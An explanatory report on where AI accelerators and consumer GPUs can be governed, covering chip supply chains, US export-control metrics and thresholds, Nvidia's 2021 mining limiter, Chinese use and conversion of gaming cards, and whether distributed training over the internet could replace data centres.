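# Where AI chips can be governed: chip designers, foundries and data centres, and why consumer processors differ

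## The path of an AI chip from design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models and normally installed in a data centre, where thousands of such chips work together. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the best-known example. Companies use these chips to train AI models and run them for users, so governments that want some influence over AI have turned to regulating the hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Newer rules and proposals would have companies record who owns each chip, check where it is, or track what customers compute on it.

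Consumer GPUs, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, are graphics processors that individuals buy, mainly for games. Accelerators were developed from them, and the two do much the same arithmetic. A rule that works for accelerators can still fail for consumer GPUs, largely because the two take different routes from the designer to the machines they end up in.

### Who handles an accelerator

An H100 starts at Nvidia, which is a design house, a company that designs and sells chips but has other companies manufacture them. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS, and the result is a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout. At this stage there is no physical chip to ship. Few firms do this work at scale. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI, lists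 Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres and rely on outside partners, which Epoch AI identifies as Broadcom for Google's TPU chips and firms such as Marvell and Alchip for Amazon's Trainium. A design house knows what its chip can do and who its direct customers are, though those customers may not be the people who will use the chip. The US government can regulate the American designers directly, while Huawei is under Chinese jurisdiction.

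Nvidia sends the files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. For the H100, this is TSMC in Taiwan. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. That figure now looks a little high, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain, made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories but have far less of this business. The foundry has the complete layout, so its engineers can tell a large AI processor from a phone chip. They also know who placed the order, but they would have to take on trust where the chip will be used two years later.

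Taiwan's government has direct authority over TSMC's factories. The United States has indirect authority, because its export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes these machines, so the Dutch government also has some influence over chip production.

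The production line turns out a bare rectangle of silicon, called the die. To become an accelerator, the die must be mounted beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised type that is the most expensive component of the finished chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the die in a single package. Separate firms such as ASE and Amkor often package simpler chips, but the OECD notes that the leading foundries have been building up their own capacity to package advanced ones. A memory maker knows little about the eventual user, but it does know that an order for high-bandwidth memory is very probably for AI chips, since gaming cards normally carry a cheaper kind. The US and several allies control exports of both this memory and the dies.

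Chips become harder to trace once they reach server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn, which mount the accelerators, commonly eight H100s to a machine, together with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database that estimates who holds the world's AI chips, notes that chip vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler. Nvidia's sales records may therefore end at a company that will never run the chip.

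A big cloud company usually buys directly from the server maker. A smaller buyer may go through a distributor, which buys machines in bulk, and then a reseller, which finds the customer and often arranges the installation. There are many such firms in many countries, and each knows mainly the next buyer. Only the last seller has a practical reason to know where the server will be installed, and it relies on the customer for that information. The exporting country can attach conditions to a licence, but it needs the help of the local government to enforce them against a reseller abroad. Most smuggling has happened at this resale stage.

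Finally, the server reaches a data-centre operator, which runs the building and its machines for itself or for paying customers. The cluster may not start up until weeks or months after delivery. The number of firms shrinks again at this stage. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also records Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue.

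The companies that use AI chips don't always own them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds, cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators, and rents it on to its own customers. The operator therefore always has the chip and knows who pays to use it, but a customer's customer may decide what it computes. Both the country where the data centre stands and the operator's home country can regulate the operator. According to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's page of its latest findings, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

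An accelerator thus passes through few companies at the start of its route, many in the middle and fairly few at the end. A gaming card starts with equally few, but the number grows at every later stage, from the chip designers to the firms that build the cards, then to shops and PC makers, and finally to millions of homes.

### Measuring chips

US export rules need a single number that tells a powerful chip from a weak one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, uses total processing performance, or TPP:

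TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. (A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and the 989 excludes the speedup from skipping zeros.) On 8-bit numbers the same chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same score. Multiplying by bit length prevents a seller from doubling or halving a chip's apparent power by quoting a different number format. The fastest gaming cards also score high enough to come under export rules.

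Researchers who add up whole fleets of chips prefer a different unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates it by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Both measures are based on specifications, but real performance also depends on factors such as memory and the links between chips.

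AI chips ship in much smaller numbers than graphics cards. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips in all, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. The market researcher Jon Peddie gives a figure of 44.8 million graphics cards for 2025 alone in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026). This figure covers boards that plug into PCs, which leaves out most laptops. An earlier report, *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025), gives sales of 12.0 million cards for $8.8 billion in one quarter, or about $730 each.

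| | AI accelerators | Consumer graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| Units | about 20 million in total by late 2025 | 44.8 million in 2025 alone |
| Price | about $25,000 for an H100 | about $730 on average |
| Rated power | 700 watts for an H100, around 1,000 for newer chips | 450 watts for an RTX 4090, a top model |
| Usual setting | clusters of thousands to hundreds of thousands | one to a PC |

The H100's price and power rating come from Epoch AI's shipment tables; its launch price was higher, at $34,000. The shift towards data centres is even larger in revenue than in unit prices. According to Epoch AI's totals, Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing averaged $37 billion a quarter between February and October 2025, about four times what the world spent on graphics cards in the third quarter of that year. Epoch AI also reports that the accelerator capacity chipmakers add each quarter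 has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Google's partner Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI counts only dedicated accelerators, so these databases include no figure for consumer cards' share of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's 66% is its share of the capacity of dedicated accelerators alone.

### Four properties, tested on a cluster and on a gaming card

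*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once they are out, whereas chips are physical objects. The paper argues that computing power is practical to regulate because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. By "AI chips" it means high-end, data-centre-grade chips, and it advises policymakers to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. The argument was therefore never meant to cover gaming cards, but comparing them against the four properties is still useful because they meet the criteria in some respects and not in others.

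Detectability means that large-scale AI work is hard to hide. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about the size of xAI's Colossus 1 when it opened in 2024, can draw 70 megawatts and would cost some $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole site needs about twice the power of its chips, or 140 megawatts in this case. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Newer sites are far bigger. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since become the largest. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites this large need grid connections, planning permits and cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images.

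Finding a data centre does not show what it is used for, since most data centres also host work unrelated to AI. Smaller clusters are also harder to identify. By the same rule of thumb, a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 1.4 megawatts, and plenty of ordinary industrial sites use that much. Detectability depends on the size of the cluster and hardly on the chip, so a single H100 is about as hard to find as a single RTX 4090. The gaming card draws less than half as much power as a microwave oven, for a few hours in the evening, in an ordinary house.

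AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants computing power has to possess a chip or rent time on one, and the holder can cut off the chip's network connection or power. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that while one customer uses a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. A data centre operator can therefore control who uses its chips. If a government bars a customer, the operator can close the account the same day.

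A gaming card is as physically excludable as an accelerator, but its owner controls who can use it. Shops sell the card to anyone who pays, and afterwards no company can restrict its use unless the designer has built a limit into the card's software, as Nvidia tried to do in 2021. Nvidia likewise cannot simply shut off an accelerator such as the H100 once it has sold it outright. Exclusion is practical for accelerators because a handful of companies, most of them within reach of a few governments, hold most of the chips.

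Quantifiability means that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. This is true of a single chip, whether a gaming card or an H100, because its TPP can be calculated from the data sheet. Totals are harder to establish. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from earnings reports and analysts' figures, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. For the last quarter of 2024, it estimates sales of H100s and the closely related H200s at 681,000, with a range from 580,000 to 797,000. Sastry and colleagues are right that chips can be counted, but counting them mostly depends on companies that have no duty to report. A data centre operator could still list every accelerator it houses by inspecting its halls.

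Nobody could make such a list for gaming cards. Peddie forecasts in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that 193 million of them will be in use by 2030, but a regulator can't tell from that total how many cards any one person or group has put together.

The supply chain for gaming cards is also concentrated. Nvidia had 90% of the desktop card market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*, which is a larger share than it has of AI computing capacity. TSMC makes most of the recent chips for these cards too. Gaming cards and AI chips also compete for capacity at the same memory factories. Card shipments normally rise 13.6% in the third quarter, but in 2026 they fell 9.9%. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, attributes the fall largely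 to AI demand, which has taken up memory capacity and pushed up prices.

A duty on the designer or the foundry could therefore cover both kinds of hardware equally easily, but it could not track a gaming card after a consumer takes it home. Concentration also helps with governing accelerators because new factories take years to build, so a buyer who is refused cannot easily go elsewhere. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the shortage has increased American leverage over who gets chips. This could change if Chinese factories catch up, and Sastry and colleagues say the facts about the supply chain may shift over time.

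Even perfect governance of accelerators would have limits. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster, but running a single copy of a finished model can take very little hardware. Sastry and colleagues concede that it is extremely difficult to find out which computers such copies run on. Their case for governing AI through computing hardware is strongest for frontier development and gets weaker as models shrink or spread.

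### Locating, registering and monitoring

Proposals for keeping track of chips often run together three things that need different information.

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. If an export licence allows an H100 to go to Malaysia, a location check gives evidence about whether the chip is there at the time of the check. It doesn't necessarily identify the current owner, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

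A chip registry is a record of individual chips, their owners and their locations, updated at each sale or move. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry among their example policies. A registry can show that a chip has changed hands four times, which a single location check would not reveal. But it relies on what people report, so a false entry remains until somebody inspects the server or compares the entry with a signal from the chip.

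Usage monitoring means measuring or checking what computation chips perform. It could be as simple as a cloud company's report that a customer ran 20,000 accelerators for two months, or as complex as a circuit on the chip that counts operations. Unlike location checks and registries, it covers remote access, where someone uses chips over a network, usually by renting them. A laboratory in one country can train a model on lawfully owned, correctly registered chips in another. Monitoring is also the most intrusive measure, since a customer's workload may be a trade secret or involve personal data. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss a form of monitoring that would protect privacy, and say the methods for doing so still need research.

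The main candidates for these duties are the design house, the foundry and the data-centre operator. The design house decides which circuits and software every unit carries, so any feature for verifying a chip's identity or location has to start there. It also makes the first sale, when a registry entry would naturally begin. The foundry can examine the design and the customer before any chip exists, and can turn down the order, but it has no further contact with the finished chips once they leave the factory. The operator has the machines in its building, so it can read their serial numbers, meter their electricity, ask tenants who they are and switch a server off. A gaming card also has a design house and a foundry, often the same ones, but its operator is whoever owns the PC.

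## Gaming cards: the 2021 mining limiter and the 2023 export rule

In 2021 Nvidia tried to control how people used its gaming cards. Graphics cards were scarce at the time, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency. Miners repeated a short calculation and earned new coins when they found a winning answer. Graphics cards could make many attempts per second, a measure miners call the hash rate. People who expected to earn back the price of a card by mining could outbid people who wanted to play games on it.

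*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February that Nvidia would limit the RTX 3060, which went on sale a week later, to about half its natural speed when mining Ethereum. The stated aim was to get GeForce cards, Nvidia's gaming line, to gamers. Nvidia would sell miners a separate product, the CMP, which had no display outputs. It also suited Nvidia that miners could not resell these as cheap second-hand gaming cards once mining stopped being profitable.

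The CMP cards were not very good value. In AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, the top model, the 90HX, made 86 million attempts per second on 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 without the limit made 98 million on 224 watts. AnandTech thought the 90HX would have to cost around $600 to make financial sense. Miners therefore had good reason to keep buying gaming cards and to want the limit removed.

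### How the limiter worked, and how it ended

A computer sends instructions to its graphics card through software called a driver. The RTX 3060's driver detected what Wuebbling calls "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and slowed the card down. Nvidia did not publish the attributes, but the algorithm was easy to detect. Each mining attempt read small pieces of data from scattered places in a table of several gigabytes, a pattern unlike that of most games. Every Ethereum miner also had to run the same calculation, because the network rejected any other.

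According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, Nvidia's spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said that the driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware carried out a secure handshake, which a modified driver would fail. He was responding to a common assumption that editing the driver would remove the mining limit.

In mid-March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia released a driver for developers that still contained internal test code, which removed the mining limit in some configurations. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* describes a new driver, numbered 466.27, that restored the limit. People who already had the faulty driver did not have to replace it, so Nvidia made RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May depend on the new one. This did not affect the cards miners already had.

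The limiter never applied to cards sold before the RTX 3060, as Nvidia said from the start. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* pointed out that the owner of a stack of RTX 3080s could update the drivers and keep mining. From May 2021 Nvidia also limited new batches of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Within months independent programmers had released mining software that recovered much of the lost speed, and by May 2022 miners could run limited cards at full speed. Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining in September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limit in a driver release the next month.

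The limiter lasted about twenty months, and for more than half of that time it slowed mining less than Nvidia intended. It's hard to say whether it got more cards to gamers. Card prices stayed high through 2021 and fell in 2022, but cryptocurrency prices also fell in 2022.

Nvidia was unlikely to keep its mining limiter intact once it had sold the cards. Owners could try to bypass it at home for as long as they liked, and nobody would see their failed attempts. Once one person succeeded, everyone else could download the bypass. A miner with a thousand limited cards could use it to nearly double the income from them. A cloud company, by contrast, could have closed the accounts of customers who mined.

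A similar limit on AI work would be even harder to build. Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation with no other use, whereas AI models rely on matrix arithmetic that modern games also use. Wuebbling's announcement of the mining limit lists AI-accelerated image upscaling as a selling point of the same cards. A driver would have to distinguish upscaling from running a chatbot, and would also have to distinguish a student's chatbot from a company's.

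### The data-centre test of October 2023

US export controls apply before a card reaches its user, and they depend on the chip's rated specifications. The first controls on AI chips, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with two accelerators for China, the A800 and the H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 for AI work but had slower links to other chips. Both ran their links at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. Buyers lost little except some efficiency in large clusters.

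The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route. The bureau said it had learned that chips below the 2022 thresholds could be "nearly comparable" in their ability to train AI models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the bureau dropped the link-speed test around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. It instead classed chips by total processing performance (TPP), performance density and whether they were "designed or marketed" for data centres.

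Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. BIS added this measure to stop buyers from getting round a limit on single chips by buying more, smaller ones. If a designer split the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the main limit of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be about 19.4, and the small chips would need a licence like the large one.

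The thresholds in the October 2023 rule came out as follows.

| Type of chip | Score | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| Data-centre chip, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | notice to BIS first |
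| Any other chip, such as a gaming GPU | TPP of 4,800 or more | notice to BIS first |
| Any other chip | TPP below 4,800 | outside this control |

For a gaming card, only the TPP threshold of 4,800 applies, not the density threshold. This exempts many cards, because TSMC makes gaming GPUs with much the same processes as accelerators, so they are dense chips too. The RTX 4070, a mid-range card that cost $599 at launch, has a TPP of about 1,860 and a die of about 295 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.3. If Nvidia had sold the same chip for data centres, it would have needed a licence to export it to China.

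The notification route is formally called License Exception Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter with a written purchase order notifies BIS of the planned shipment, and BIS and other agencies have 25 calendar days to review it. The exporter then gets either a confirmation number or a refusal. One notice can cover repeated shipments under the same order. Exporters cannot use the exception for military buyers or military uses. They could use it without notice for sales to a wider group of countries where BIS worried that chips would be diverted to places or users their authorisation did not allow.

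The exception also covers transfers inside China, and BIS required no notice for these. A distributor could import a card for gamers and later resell it to an AI company without telling BIS, provided that the buyer was not military or otherwise restricted.

### Cards made to fit under the lines

The RTX 4090 was the fastest gaming card on sale when the rule came out. It performs about 661 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

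661 × 8 ≈ 5,285

That is about 10% over the 4,800 line. Nvidia could have used the notification route for the card, but within ten weeks it instead announced a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with 14 of the chip's 128 processor blocks switched off. This lowered the score to about 4,700, so nine of the Chinese cards have about the same total score as eight of the originals.

Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, scores about 6,700, and the RTX 5090D for China scores about 4,750, which is 1% under the export limit. A second version of the 5090D followed in August 2025. It has the same arithmetic score, but 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a quarter less memory bandwidth.

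| Chip | Intended market | TPP | Density | Position under the October 2023 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | data centres in China | about 5,000 | 6.0 | licence |
| H800 | data centres in China | about 15,800 | 19.4 | licence |
| H20 | data centres in China | about 2,370 | 2.9 | below both tiers |
| RTX 4090 | gamers | about 5,285 | 8.7 | notice |
| RTX 4090D | gamers in China | about 4,700 | 7.7 | outside the control |
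| RTX 5090 | gamers | about 6,700 | 8.9 | notice |
| RTX 5090D | gamers in China | about 4,750 | 6.3 | outside the control |

The same thing happened with an accelerator, the H20. Nvidia designed it after the 2023 rule covered the A800 and H800, and its TPP is just below 2,400, where the lower tier begins. Its arithmetic is about 15% as fast as an H100's, but its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Running a finished language model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the H20 was much better for that work than its TPP suggested. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could not use.

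In each case Nvidia did what the law allowed, and a company with Chinese customers could hardly be expected to cut its products' performance further than the law required. But the rule forced Nvidia to remove most of an accelerator's arithmetic speed, compared with 11% of the RTX 4090's. The limit has since required larger cuts to gaming cards, because BIS set it at a fixed level and the cards have improved. The RTX 5090D's score is 29% lower than that of the card it is based on.

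Ordinary gaming cards are approaching the fixed TPP line of 4,800, even though BIS wrote that its exemption was meant to keep the new limits from covering more and more chips that were not for data centres. Nvidia's second-best gaming card went from a TPP of about 3,120 with the RTX 4080 to about 3,600 with the RTX 5080, an increase of about 15%. Two more increases of that percentage would bring a card of this class roughly to the line. BIS foresaw some of this and asked the public in 2023 how it could refine the parameters.

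### Gaming cards in Chinese servers

Chinese companies use gaming cards for AI on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, published in October 2026, relays a *Financial Times* report that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. The figure comes from people in the industry and doesn't separate cards that comply with the export rules from any that don't.

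If all million cards were RTX 5090Ds, their combined TPP would roughly equal that of 300,000 H100s, or 425,000 if they were all unrestricted RTX 5090s. Either amount is well below Epoch AI's estimate for the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, but would still be a very large addition to China's AI computing power. These totals overstate how useful the cards would be for AI, because gaming cards have less memory than accelerators and slower connections to each other, which matters a lot when training a model across many of them.

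An ordinary gaming card does not fit well in a server because its cooler is three or four slots thick and blows hot air around inside the case. Servers need thin cards that push the air out at the back. Workshops in China have adapted gaming cards to meet this need. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarises a Tom's Hardware report on a leaked video in which workers remove the chips and memory from RTX 5090s and put them on new boards with server-style fans. The Polish site Benchmark.pl's *GeForce RTX 5090 znika ze sklepów* (2026) also describes the cards in the recordings as new.

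The report's estimate of thousands of conversions a day is weaker evidence than the leaked video it rests on, because footage can't show how many days a year a workshop runs at that rate. But the trade itself is well established. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a field investigation in Asia, found middlemen who match buyers with suppliers, and independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. Since about 2024, sellers have offered rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount.

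Some cards reach China by smuggling. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (Connor, 2026) describes a case in which US prosecutors accuse the head of a California technology company of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. The case involves RTX 4090 and 5090 cards. These are allegations, but they are consistent with how much performance the cards offer for their price. At its launch price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 cost about 30 cents per point of TPP, while an H100 at $25,000 costs about $1.60. According to Fox and Lion, custom versions of the RTX 5090 now start at $8,500, US shops have almost none left, and Nvidia has reportedly stopped making the card. Even at $8,500, it offers more TPP per dollar than the H100.

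Nvidia has had its own rule against this sort of use since late 2017, when it added a clause to the GeForce software licence that excludes deployment in data centres. The clause makes an exception for blockchain processing, which includes Ethereum mining. Nvidia's interest was commercial, since companies that can run GeForce cards in servers have less reason to buy accelerators at many times the price.

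The clause covers the driver and related software, not the card, but a card is of little use for AI without Nvidia's software. A large Western cloud company would probably obey, because Nvidia could sue it or cut off its supply of accelerators. A workshop in Shenzhen that buys cards through middlemen has much less to fear, because Nvidia would have to find out where its software was running, identify the user and bring a case in a Chinese court. The licence does give Nvidia a good argument under American law that it does not market GeForce cards for data centres, whatever buyers do with them.

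### The three-million-card order

The largest gap in the data-centre test may be legal sales rather than smuggling. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a new Nvidia card for professional workstations. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), the cards cost about $11,400 each and comply with US export rules. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million in total. One source said Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and another said partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for.

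These companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference, which means running trained models for users, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. None of them needs a million workstations, but Nvidia designed the card for workstations, and the 2023 test was based on design and marketing rather than on buyers' plans. BIS also wrote that test mainly with the training of large models in mind, and inference needs less computing power per chip than training does.

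Chinese companies had largely passed over the RTX 6000D, a similar card that Nvidia cut down for China in 2025. Stan attributes this to hopes that Washington would soon allow something better. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, writes that buyers found the card too expensive for what it could do. Nvidia has since discontinued it, and its price in China has reportedly doubled. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that it is becoming harder for Chinese companies both to rent chips abroad and to buy compliant cards.

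If each RTX PRO 5500 had a TPP just under 4,800, three million of them would have about as much computing power as 900,000 H100s. Delivering 5% to 10% of the cards would reduce that to the equivalent of 45,000 to 90,000 H100s. For now, a shortage of cards is limiting these purchases more than the export rule is. The rule does make computing more expensive. At $11,400 a card, the Chinese companies would pay at least $2.40 per point of TPP, about 50% more than for an H100.

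### Buying a gaming card in late 2026

The regulations have changed several times since 2023. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security amended the licence requirement for advanced chips in January 2025 and corrected the amendment the following month (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rules on what Nvidia can sell to China still broadly separate data-centre chips from other chips. Chinese companies cannot buy the B300, a current accelerator, and the US government reviews exports of the older H200 case by case. The RTX PRO 5500 is among the strongest chips Chinese companies can still buy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the restrictions have reduced the company's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from near monopoly to effectively nothing.

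Anyone in the United States may buy an RTX 5090 for their own use, and export law applies only if the card is going abroad. In October 2026, however, the retail chain Micro Center began requiring buyers to show photo identification, state where the card will go and sign a form promising that it will stay in the country (Morales, 2026, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*). According to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026), the form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, though no federal rule appears to require it.

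The form shows on a small scale what tracking gaming cards would involve. It may put off a casual smuggler, and a false statement on it could later help a prosecutor. But a shop cannot check whether the card reaches the address on the form, and an honest buyer may sell it the next year to someone who has not signed a form. A record of serial numbers would not help much against the workshops in the leaked video either, because the number a shop can read is on the card, and the workers move the chip to a different board.

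### Whether to exempt consumer cards

The main argument for leaving gaming cards alone is that registering every card sold would mean collecting names and addresses from millions of people who have nothing to do with AI. Each of them would lose some privacy and time, and each second-hand sale would need paperwork. The government would gain little, because a single card adds almost nothing to anyone's ability to build a leading model. BIS took a similar view of paperwork in 2023 when it answered a comment about its supercomputer controls. It encouraged exporters to obtain statements from users but did not expect them "from every computer user in China".

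Export rules could also frighten sellers into doing more than the law requires. Commenters on the 2022 controls warned BIS that smaller companies would "over-comply" with rules they did not fully understand. Micro Center's form could be an example, although the chain may only have wanted to keep its cards out of a smuggling case.

However, there is evidence that buyers can get around the distinction between gaming and server cards. A million gaming and workstation cards in one year is too many to be explained by a few enthusiasts, and the workshops can remove the physical difference between a gaming card and a server card with about an hour of soldering. Nvidia's redesigned cards show that the 4,800 threshold limits the speed of each card sold to Chinese buyers, who can make up the difference by buying more cards. Supporters of tighter rules could reasonably ask why the label on a card should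 determine whether the same silicon needs a licence.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different sales. The privacy and cost objections concern a person who buys one card in a shop. They carry little weight for a million-card order from ByteDance, or for the 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s that Shenzhen-listed Tansun disclosed in October 2026, according to 권. Nvidia and its distributors know about orders of that size before they ship anything. A control that depended on the quantity and the buyer, as well as the chip's design, could cover those orders without asking gamers for identification. It would be less effective against the converted RTX 5090s, since smugglers can split a large purchase into many small ones across hundreds of shops.

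## Distributed training: can pooled consumer cards replace a data centre?

If a developer could link enough gaming cards over the internet to train a leading model, a government that watched only data centres would miss the training run. Several groups have trained models over the internet since 2024, though on a small scale and mostly with data-centre accelerators.

### Why training needs chips close together

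Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of small steps. The hardware has to hold the parameters, a proposed change to each one (the gradient) and some running averages. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1,120 gigabytes, which requires the memory of 14 H100s (80 gigabytes each) or 47 RTX 4090s (24 gigabytes each).

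Developers add many more chips to finish training sooner. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the groups average their gradients to keep the copies identical, and no group can start the next step until this exchange is complete. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters, each group's gradients take up about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits per gradient.

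| Link | Speed in each direction | Time to send 17 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Between H100s in one server | 450 gigabytes per second | 0.04 seconds |
| Between servers in a data centre | about 50 gigabytes per second | 0.3 seconds |
| Home broadband, uploading | 60 megabits per second | 38 minutes |

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each exchange would take about eight days over home connections, so the 235,000 exchanges in a full training run would take about 5,000 years.

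### How low-communication training works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a way round this problem. The name is short for distributed low-communication training, and the method has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, up to about 500.
3. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives the combined change from all those steps.
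4. The sites exchange these changes, average them and apply the result to the shared model, from which everyone starts the next round.

With eight sites, the method worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

Later versions also shrink each exchange. In the Covenant-72B run of 2026, a site sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096. Each one took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, whereas a full exchange uses 32 bits for every number:

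(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each site kept the changes it didn't send and added them to later rounds. The sites also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than with a full exchange at every step.

These savings make training less efficient because the copies drift apart while they train separately, and the loss of efficiency grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computing as a centralised one.

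Memory is a bigger obstacle for gaming cards. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes each DiLoCo copy as ideally running on chips with fast links between them. A single gaming card cannot hold a copy of a large model, so DiLoCo alone is better suited to joining servers or data centres than home PCs.

The company Pluralis Research instead divides the model. Each card holds a few layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result over the internet to a card with the next layers. This adds traffic at every step, so Pluralis compresses the results about a hundredfold.

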